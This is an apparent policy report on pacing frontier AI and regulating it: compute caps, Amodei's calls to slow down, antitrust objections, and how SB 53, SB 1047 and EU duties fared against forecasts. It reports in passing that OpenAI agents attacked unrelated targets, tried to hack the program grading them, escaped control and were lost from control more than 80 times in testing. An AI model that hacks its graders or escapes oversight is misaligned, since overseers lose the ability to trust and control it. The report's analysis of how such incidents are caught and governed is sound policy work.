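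Some drafts of the system would be more intrusive than others. Scher and colleagues would monitor where AI researchers work, as well as any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2024, so the monitoring would cover many university laboratories. A licence that starts at 10^25 operations would affect far fewer people.

As training becomes more efficient, any compute cap has to become more intrusive to keep working. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 4.6 × 10^24 within three years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better methods would soon make any fixed cap outdated. They suggest that an expert panel revise the cap regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before.

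Each cut to the cap would bring more organisations under the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known facilities, tracking new chips and finding undeclared facilities. They expect the first two to keep working fairly well as the cap falls, but the third to fail, because small facilities look much like other buildings. They also set aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part politically.

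A fixed cap on training compute would still slow progress. Suppose training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year while methods improve sixfold, so that effective compute grows 24-fold. Once developers reach the cap, effective compute grows only sixfold a year, and a hundredfold gain takes about 31 months instead of 17. But the cap has no effect until developers reach it. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap of 10^27 would have allowed them.

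### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen warns that slowing AI would lead to deaths, though nobody knows how many. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to six million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

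In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%. If the catastrophe is treated as everyone's death, a year's pause would have to remove nearly two thirds of the risk on the sceptics' estimate, but less than half a percent of the risk on the concerned group's. This objection therefore depends on a low estimate of risk more than any other in this section.

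The calculation leaves out people who have not been born yet, and counting them would favour caution. It also assumes that each year of delay at the frontier loses a year of medical progress. Doctors and drug companies would keep their existing models during a pause, and might take years to make full use of them, so the loss could be much smaller. If AI would add one percentage point a year to world economic growth, a year's delay would also leave the world roughly $1 trillion a year poorer than it would have been.

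Pessimists can accept all of this. Amodei has written that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Amodei's call for pacing

On 12 September 2026, Amodei nevertheless asked the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

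He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

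Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now the models are good material for research, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

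Belrose and Amodei agree that safety research needs capable models, but Amodei uses this point to argue for slowing down. His argument is incomplete because next year's models will be even more useful for research, so someone could use the same reasoning to delay a slowdown forever. He also needs to claim that the danger is now growing faster than researchers' understanding. The summer's incidents support that claim but don't prove it.

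Other laboratory leaders mostly welcomed the essay. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who backed it within hours. Altman wrote that no competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness, and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators, though some technology leaders resented the suggestion that companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Supporters of the idea did not commit to a particular delay by backing it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, called the fears overblown.

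Trump rejected a slowdown. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for the predictions. The next day he called an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he thought any slowdown would squander America's lead over China. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. About two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which included outside evaluation but no limit on pace.

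### Sacks and the cartel charge

David Sacks suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted something for themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that he told them to slow down if they wished, since they were the frontier and could agree not to build superintelligence. He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

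AI developers that agree with each other to pause or slow down could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade unreasonably, and American courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap work would endanger the public. Rivals may also abuse cooperation on safety. In 1969 the American government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt.

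*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit by four consumers who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI. The consumers rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. They may struggle to prove that a deal existed, because companies can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing with each other to carry it out.

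Sacks was right that a company needs no waiver to slow down alone. But Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited three months could lose its lead while the frontier advanced almost as fast as before. An agreement would solve this problem by restraining competition, but that restraint would also make it legally dangerous.

Companies that arranged a slowdown could profit from it, because their existing models would stay valuable for longer and they would spend less on training. Whether the public also gained would depend on the terms. An agreement to delay one kind of research until outsiders had checked a model is easier to defend than one that also covered prices or let the members decide who could join.

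Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by requiring every frontier company to wait, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Sacks's objection to an approval process would rule out some versions of such a law, and he would rely on product liability instead. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about harms they can pay for, but it is a much weaker deterrent against damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, which could exceed a company's value.

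### Critics who want the government to set the pace

Critics who were not Trump's allies also distrusted the companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed that Amodei was sincere but argued that his proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was leading the race, and that the company could revise them whenever they hindered it. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering.

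Karpf objected mainly to the outside evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can punish the bank. Karpf predicted that an evaluator who works at Anthropic, does the same work as its employees and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after Andersen had approved its accounts.

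Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested. Karpf wants stronger government enforcement and Sacks wants no approval regime, but both give good reasons not to treat a company's voluntary promise as proof that it has slowed down.

### The November principles

Amodei's sequel at the end of November moved closer to what Karpf wanted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

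1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the laboratories.
4. A "speed limit" makes companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
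5. Companies may not train or release models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match.

He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they could not. The first two reasons are also the optimists' objections. Yet the fifth principle would amount to a pause for a company whose safety work has fallen behind, and that pause would end when the company had results, not on a set date.

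Anthropic also took some voluntary steps. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work before then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The gap fits Karpf's prediction about revising promises, but it also shows that a company feels able to do little alone.

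A fixed wait slows development by a larger proportion as self-improvement speeds up. If a company builds a new generation every 120 days, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to the cycle, and a 90-day wait adds at most 75%. The 14-day wait would do little in the case Amodei fears most, in which AI could produce a successor almost immediately. It would still allow 26 generations a year, whereas a 90-day wait would allow only four.

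Several of the older objections hardly apply to waits of this length. Safety researchers would keep access to the newest models. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a six-week delay could leave an overhang of at most 30%, compared with the hundredfold jump that a two-year stop might produce. Inspectors would work inside a few companies that are already known. A more efficient training method would get around a compute cap but not the speed limit, because the speed limit depends on what a model can do. Regulators would, however, need reliable tests of capability.

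The objections to licensing also apply to the second principle, since officials or licensed testers who can block training have more power over newcomers than any American frontier law now gives them. The objection about China also remains, and it gets stronger as the delay gets longer. A wait of 14 or even 90 days would use up only part of a lead of six to twelve months, but the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up all of it unless export controls widen the lead or China slows down as well.

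## What frontier laws were predicted to cost and what followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so forecasts about its effects cannot be tested. Most of the dated predictions about frontier laws concern that bill, and the effects of SB 53, the law California has now, are a poor test of them. In its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. Companies that stay in California under SB 53 might still have left under SB 1047, which included a duty of care, yearly audits and penalties tied to training costs. Only departures caused by SB 53 would be strong evidence about SB 1047, because a company that left over the lighter law would almost certainly have left over the heavier one.

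That leaves two sets of rules to test. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The New York and Illinois laws start in 2027.

### The forecasts

Opponents of SB 1047 mostly predicted that companies and money would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its August 2024 letter that developers would probably build their products elsewhere rather than accept the bill's shutdown duty. The industry group Chamber of Progress called the perjury penalty "a surefire way to force developers to flee" in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, though legislators later removed it. The R Street coalition expected the bill to chill investment and cause stagnation. In the statement CalChamber publicised, the university researchers said the bill would weaken California's position as a global AI hub. Wiener, however, had written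 in July that San Francisco and Silicon Valley were "a big thing, and that's not going to change".

There are fewer forecasts about the laws now in force. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it risked squeezing out startups and entrenching the biggest companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* expects the law's regular reports to create a continuous feedback loop between companies and officials, and treats safety and innovation as mutually reinforcing. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, predicting that it would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe.

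| Forecast | Made by | Law | Measure that would test it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will build elsewhere | Andreessen Horowitz, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Where frontier developers put their researchers | Untestable |
| Investment will fall | R Street coalition, August 2024 | SB 1047 | California's share of American AI investment | Untestable |
| California will weaken as an AI hub | University researchers, August 2024 | SB 1047 | Its share of AI researchers and new AI companies | Untestable |
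| The industry will stay | Wiener, July 2024 | SB 1047 | The same three measures | Untestable |
| Developers will do more safety research | Bengio, 2024 | SB 1047 | Safety's share of research spending | Untestable |
| Startups will lose ground to the largest companies | McCune, September 2025 | SB 53 | Startups' share of AI funding | Too early to score |
| The burden will be light | Assembly committee, September 2025 | SB 53 | Added cost as a share of revenue | Probably right |
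| Reports will keep officials informed | Brookings | SB 53 | Share of serious incidents that reach the state through reports | Wrong in the largest known case |
| Europe will get fewer frontier models, or get them late | Joel Kaplan, July 2025 | EU duties | Delay between American and European release | Mostly wrong so far |

Supporters of SB 1047 also warned that without a law California might act only after a disaster. In the two years after the veto, no harm occurred on the scale the bill defined, which was mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Supporters didn't say when a disaster would happen, so two years without one doesn't refute their warning.

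Andreessen Horowitz's forecast that developers would leave California depends on whether leaving would have freed them from SB 1047. The firm complained that the bill's text required no connection with California, and if courts had read it that way, moving to Texas would not have exempted anyone. The firm also argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, in which case developers could have escaped the bill by leaving. Even then, a developer that moved its researchers but kept its Californian customers might still have had to comply. The number of companies that leave is therefore a poor measure of how burdensome a law is.

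In the letter, Andreessen Horowitz also counted at least three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations and expected the number that the bill covered to triple within a year, bringing in many startups. But 3 × 10^25 was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. A new model needed 10^26 operations to be covered, so even if the firm's count had tripled, it would have been weak evidence of how many companies had duties under the bill.

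### Frameworks and the first compliance check

SB 53 got companies to put their promises in writing. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it, and OpenAI followed in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The tier determines which precautions the company takes.

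The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then compared OpenAI's releases with this framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assign no tiers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and pointed to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework. Those evaluations rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

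The complaint looks well founded based on the published documents, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, and no court has ruled. If the allegations are right, the company could owe at most $3 million for three violations.

Whatever a court decides, the episode is some evidence for the supporters' forecast of better oversight. Because the company had published a commitment, a small nonprofit with no access to its models could check whether the company had kept it. The episode also points to a way the law could fail. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the choice of rules is "totally up to" the companies. A developer that gets into trouble for breaking a precise promise has a good reason to make a vaguer one next year.

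### Incidents the law did not catch

Developers and the public can report critical safety incidents through a confidential portal, which the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute keeps individual reports out of public records and doesn't require the office to publish yearly totals until 2027, so the public can't yet tell how many reports, if any, developers filed in the law's first year.

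The largest known incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed even though SB 53 did not require it to, as Constantin recounts. Attorney General Rob Bonta used other powers to pursue the company. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, as first reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

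The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company missed earlier signs of escape, broke its own internal policies and resisted his requests for details. He also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October the company had published only 19 cases of misbehaving agents. The two counts may use different definitions, and the allegations have not been proven in court.

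Both sides can cite this lawsuit. Andreessen Horowitz had argued in 2024 that existing law already forbids the serious harms, and the complaint is based on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. But the prosecutor used those laws after the break-in, and he needed subpoenas to learn a number that a reporting law could have given him as the incidents happened. SB 53 could not have given him that number, because its narrow definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most losses of control that hurt nobody. Its supporters were right that companies don't volunteer everything, but the law doesn't make up for that as they expected.

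Pho reports that Wiener thinks his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have served the state better and that signing the narrower law instead was a mistake. SB 1047's text gives him some support. Under the bill, a model acting on its own, without a user's request, was a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents might well qualify, and OpenAI would then have had to report it within 72 hours of learning of it or having good grounds to suspect it. But Wiener is judging his own bill, and it is not public whether the experimental models exceeded its compute and cost thresholds.

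Europe's reporting duty has had similar problems. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and has not said whether it told European officials about the June breach of the Australian health portal. The duty applies to "serious incidents", which the Act defines mostly in terms of deaths, serious damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. The institute supports reading the duty more broadly, in line with its purpose, and giving companies better incentives to report voluntarily.

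These gaps matter especially for SB 53 because its main purpose is to collect evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California still has to decide how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. One contributor has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

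### What compliance costs

Developers don't report the cost of complying with SB 53 separately, and a total would be misleading because it would include work they would have done without the law. Suppose Tallis, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, spends $8 million a year on its framework, tests, reports and lawyers, or 0.4% of its revenue. If it would have done three quarters of this work anyway, SB 53 adds only $2 million, or 0.1%. Opponents tend to quote the total, while supporters tend to quote the added cost. The added cost is the right figure for judging the law, but it depends on what the company would have done otherwise.

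There are good reasons to think the added cost is small. Cal OES notes that the major developers were already publishing frameworks before they had to. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while the more modest ones that became law mirrored what companies were doing. AEI, despite its free-market outlook, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, though this is a judgement about design and doesn't measure cost.

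OpenAI's own behaviour is slightly better evidence. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it became the first large laboratory to ask California to strengthen the law, which it would be unlikely to do if it found the duties ruinous. However, it could have asked because it had just suffered an embarrassing incident or wanted its rivals to face the same rules.

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 costs companies little or simply has little effect on them. If Tallis considered only money, it would compare the $2 million it spends each year with the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and might decide to break the law occasionally. Its reputation and customers give it other reasons to comply. But if SB 53 costs almost nothing because companies were already doing the work, it cannot also have greatly improved their safety practice.

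The cost forecasts for SB 1047 were more plausible. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill's $100 million threshold would spare few startups the legal costs, because several had raised more than that to train models. SB 53's threshold depends on revenue instead, so a startup that has raised $300 million but sold very little avoids nearly all the heavier duties. McCune's forecast could come true only indirectly, for example if investors worry about what happens once a startup grows past the threshold.

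### Releases in Europe

Andreessen Horowitz gave two examples in 2024 to show that companies withdraw from heavily regulated markets. One was Meta's decision to withhold its image-and-text models from Europe, which had more to do with data protection than with duties on frontier models. The other was Apple's warning that it might hold back AI features. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and released most of the features in Europe the following spring.

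European users had often waited for AI products before the duties for general-purpose models existed. Google's Bard chatbot reached them in July 2023, nearly four months after its US release. They waited about ten months for Anthropic's Claude app, which arrived in May 2024, and almost three months for OpenAI's video generator Sora, which arrived in February 2025. Joel Kaplan's forecast is therefore correct only if the waits have since become longer or more common.

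So far that doesn't seem to have happened. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and America at the same time on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code that Meta rejected. Developers also kept publishing open-weight models. Europeans had to wait for GPT-5.6 in 2026 because of a request from officials in Washington.

The record is short, however, and companies may behave differently now that the European Commission can fine them. Release dates also don't show whether the code discourages companies from developing frontier models in Europe, which Joel Kaplan also predicted. It will take years to find out, and Europe had few such companies to begin with.

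### Why a boom proves little

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that California still dominates the industry. When Newsom signed it, his office said the San Francisco Bay Area had received more than half of the world's venture investment in AI startups in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and in a November complaint the attorney general described the state as home to many of the companies at the forefront of AI. Complete figures for the law's first year won't be available until 2027.

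Even accurate investment totals would not show the law's effect, because better models, cheaper computing and investors' expectations all affect them far more than a duty to publish a safety plan does. For example, if investment in Californian AI companies grew from $100 billion to $160 billion in a year but would have grown to $163 billion without the law, the law would have cost the state $3 billion in investment even though the total rose by $60 billion.

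A fall in technology shares is no better evidence of the effects of frontier laws than a rise. American technology shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. An opponent of state AI laws could blame them for the fall as easily as a supporter could have credited them with the rise a few months earlier. Andreessen Horowitz made this kind of argument in 2024, when it noted that California ranked only ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs. No frontier law existed then, so the ranking and the job losses must have had other causes.

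### A comparison that could measure the effect

Researchers would need companies or models that are alike except that the law covers only some of them. Under SB 53's revenue threshold, a frontier developer with $510 million in revenue has heavier duties than one with $490 million, although the two are otherwise much the same. With dozens of developers on each side, a researcher could compare how quickly they hired, raised money and released models. But the country has only about five frontier developers, most of them far above the threshold. A company could also delay some sales to stay below it, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

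The European threshold is more useful because it applies to models rather than companies, and many more models come close to it. A researcher could record how long each model took to reach Europe after its American release, then compare those above and below 10^25 FLOP, before and after August 2025. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Average delay in reaching Europe | Before the duties | After the duties | Change |
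|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 30 days | 50 days | +20 days |
| Models below 10^25 FLOP | 20 days | 25 days | +5 days |

The smaller models also took longer after August 2025, so something other than the systemic-risk duties added about five days. Subtracting those five days from the 20 leaves an estimated 15 days for the duties. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the duties, delays for large and small models would have changed by the same amount. That assumption could fail if, for example, European data protection officials paid more attention to the largest models. The researcher would also have to rely on developers' own compute figures, or on outside estimates that Jared Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude.

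The most common mistake is to compare California before and after the law, and anyone can avoid it without waiting for such a study.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The best measurements of this kind concern a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations collect and use personal data. Lawmakers adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue (INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*). *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) uses difference-in-differences to compare venture deals in Europe with deals in the United States before and after the law took effect.

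MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports their finding that, relative to the United States, Europe had 17.6% fewer deals and its average deal was 39.6% smaller. Among companies up to three years old, the number of deals fell by 19%.

Opponents of regulation soon turned this into a more dramatic claim. ITIF, a technology policy group, wrote in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) that venture investment in European technology companies had dropped by more than 50% since the law. The figure seems to come from multiplying the two results (0.824 × 0.604 is about 0.50). But Jia and colleagues also estimated the total directly, and found a drop of $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million a week for each country and type of technology, or about 15%. One likely reason for the gap is that a few very large deals make up much of the money,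 so the percentage drop in the typical deal is a poor guide to the drop in the total. ITIF also described a fall *relative to America* as a fall in Europe. The relative measure would go down if American investment rose by a tenth while European investment stayed level.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the version Jia, Jin and Wagman published in Marketing Science in 2021, added the rest of the world as a second comparison. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* puts the relative fall in investment at 36%. The fall was much larger after the law took effect in 2018 than in the two years between its adoption and that date. It was greatest for companies that were new, depended on data or sold to consumers. This pattern makes the finding more convincing, because the law would be expected to burden those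 companies most, while a general European slowdown would probably have hit others just as hard.

Later research suggests how the law might have had this effect. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead deals in Europe or to invest there alone. The lead investor usually does most of the work of judging a startup, which may have become harder for Americans who had to assess compliance with an unfamiliar law from abroad.

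The comparison has limits even for data protection. American companies with European customers also had to obey the GDPR, which would make the law's effect look too small. Money that moved from Europe to America would make the effect look too large, because it lowers the European total and raises the American one. A fall in investment also does not necessarily harm the public, since the law was working as legislators intended if investors stopped funding companies that misused personal data.

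None of these percentages should be applied to SB 53. The GDPR covers organisations of every size that handle Europeans' personal data, even a three-person startup with a mailing list, while SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of very large companies. Most of the measured damage was to young companies, to which SB 53 mostly does not apply. The GDPR's fines are also much larger. For Tallis, the maximum would be $80 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

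The studies are only slightly more relevant to SB 1047. Like the GDPR, that bill had large penalties and vague standards that an outside investor would have found hard to assess, but it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The studies are most relevant to rules that small companies can't avoid. If California's legislature adopts the baseline standards for *all* AI companies that the governor's office announced in November, investors would probably react more as they did to the GDPR than as they have to SB 53.

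## Whether low risk estimates or other commitments drive the opposition

AI investors made many of the forecasts of what frontier laws would cost, and many of the warnings about what AI could do without such laws come from people who build it. Each side suspects the other of hiding its real reasons. A useful test of a particular opponent's reasons is whether they would change their mind about a rule if they thought a catastrophe was more likely.

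Suppose two economists both put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and both oppose a licence for frontier models. The first thinks the danger is too small to justify the burden of a licence, but would accept one if she put the chance at 10%. The second thinks no agency can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, so he would still oppose the licence at 10%. Both are optimists, but their low risk estimate explains only the first economist's opposition.

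### Other reasons to oppose a rule

Distrust of the state can grow as estimates of AI's danger rise. Howard, for example, would have more reason to oppose licensing if AI proved more powerful than he expected.

Someone who values open science should oppose limits on open-weight models but have little objection to a duty to report incidents. If they oppose both equally strongly, openness is probably not their main reason.

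Rivalry with China is another common reason for opposition. Stan (2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage (*What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). People who worry mainly about this should object much less to a treaty that binds China too. A higher estimate of the risk could make them either more or less willing to accept limits, since it is a reason both to slow down and to stop a hostile government from developing advanced AI first.

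Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that restrictive rules would work. People who sincerely hold this view should favour other ways of dealing with the same dangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor do favour some, such as screening DNA orders.

If money drives the opposition, people's positions should follow what a rule would cost them. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose SB 1047 "irrespective of its content". Andreessen Horowitz kept opposing the bill after the August amendments had met several of its complaints, which fits his prediction, but the firm had also objected to the duty of care, which the amendments left in place. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Anthropic moved from hesitation to support after legislators took up its suggestions, even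 though it would have had the same duties as its rivals.

### Low and high estimates, for and against

If risk estimates determined people's positions, everyone who rated the risk low would oppose the rules and everyone who rated it high would support them. The table sorts some prominent figures by how likely they think AI is to destroy humanity or do something comparably bad, and by their position on one rule.

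| Stated risk | Against the rule | For the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Andrew Ng (SB 1047); Yann LeCun (SB 1047) | Gary Marcus (SB 1047) |
| High | OpenAI (SB 1047); Dario Amodei (a pause) | Elon Musk (SB 1047); Geoffrey Hinton (SB 1047) |

LeCun is the clearest example of an opponent whose position should depend on his estimate of the risk. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", and he had complained on X that year that laws on AI research rested on an illusion of existential risk. If he stopped believing the risk was an illusion, he would lose a large part of his case, but he would still have his arguments for open models.

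Ng is harder to classify. His remark about overpopulation on Mars suggests that he considers the risk low, but he gives no probability in his main argument against SB 1047, the one about electric motors. He told Goldman that there were "sensible proposals for AI regulations" and that SB 1047 was not one of them. He also said he would love to see a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography, so he does not object to all AI laws.

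In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports OpenAI's reasons as being that Congress should handle the issue, that the bill raised national security concerns, and that companies would leave California. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely could hold all three views. Wiener complained that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of his bill.

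In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. His position depends heavily on China and on the benefits he expects from AI, so a somewhat higher risk estimate would probably not reverse it.

Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. That August he wrote that SB 1047 was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. The bill could have covered his own AI company, although the company was also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

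Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defended SB 1047 at length but has put the chance of extinction at about 1 percent, close to Belrose and Pope's estimate. He thought smaller disasters were much more likely and were reason enough to want the bill. Some of the Hollywood actors who supported SB 1047 may also have considered the risk of extinction low. Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and backed the bill out of a general dislike of AI, but he named no one.

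Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit in the table because they think nobody knows the probability. They also reject licences but support transparency laws, so they would belong in a different column for each rule.

Every cell has someone in it, so a person's estimate does not determine their position. But hand-picked cases can't show how strongly the two are connected. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 might rate the risk low and oppose a rule, 40 might rate it high and support the rule, and 10 might fall in each of the other two cells. Every cell would be occupied, but the correlation between estimate and position would still be 0.6, which is strong for survey answers about politics.

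### What surveys can add

A good survey would ask the same people how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they support a particular law. The best-known surveys come close but don't do exactly this.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority. These percentages set a minimum for how many of the less worried researchers wanted more priority for safety, though they don't show how the two answers were correlated. If 55% gave at least a 10% chance and the same people answered both questions, then at least 17% of the sample, or over a third of the less worried group, gave a lower figure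 and still wanted more emphasis on safety.

Wanting more safety research doesn't imply supporting a law, though. Many optimists would gladly have governments pay for research but would oppose any limit on training.

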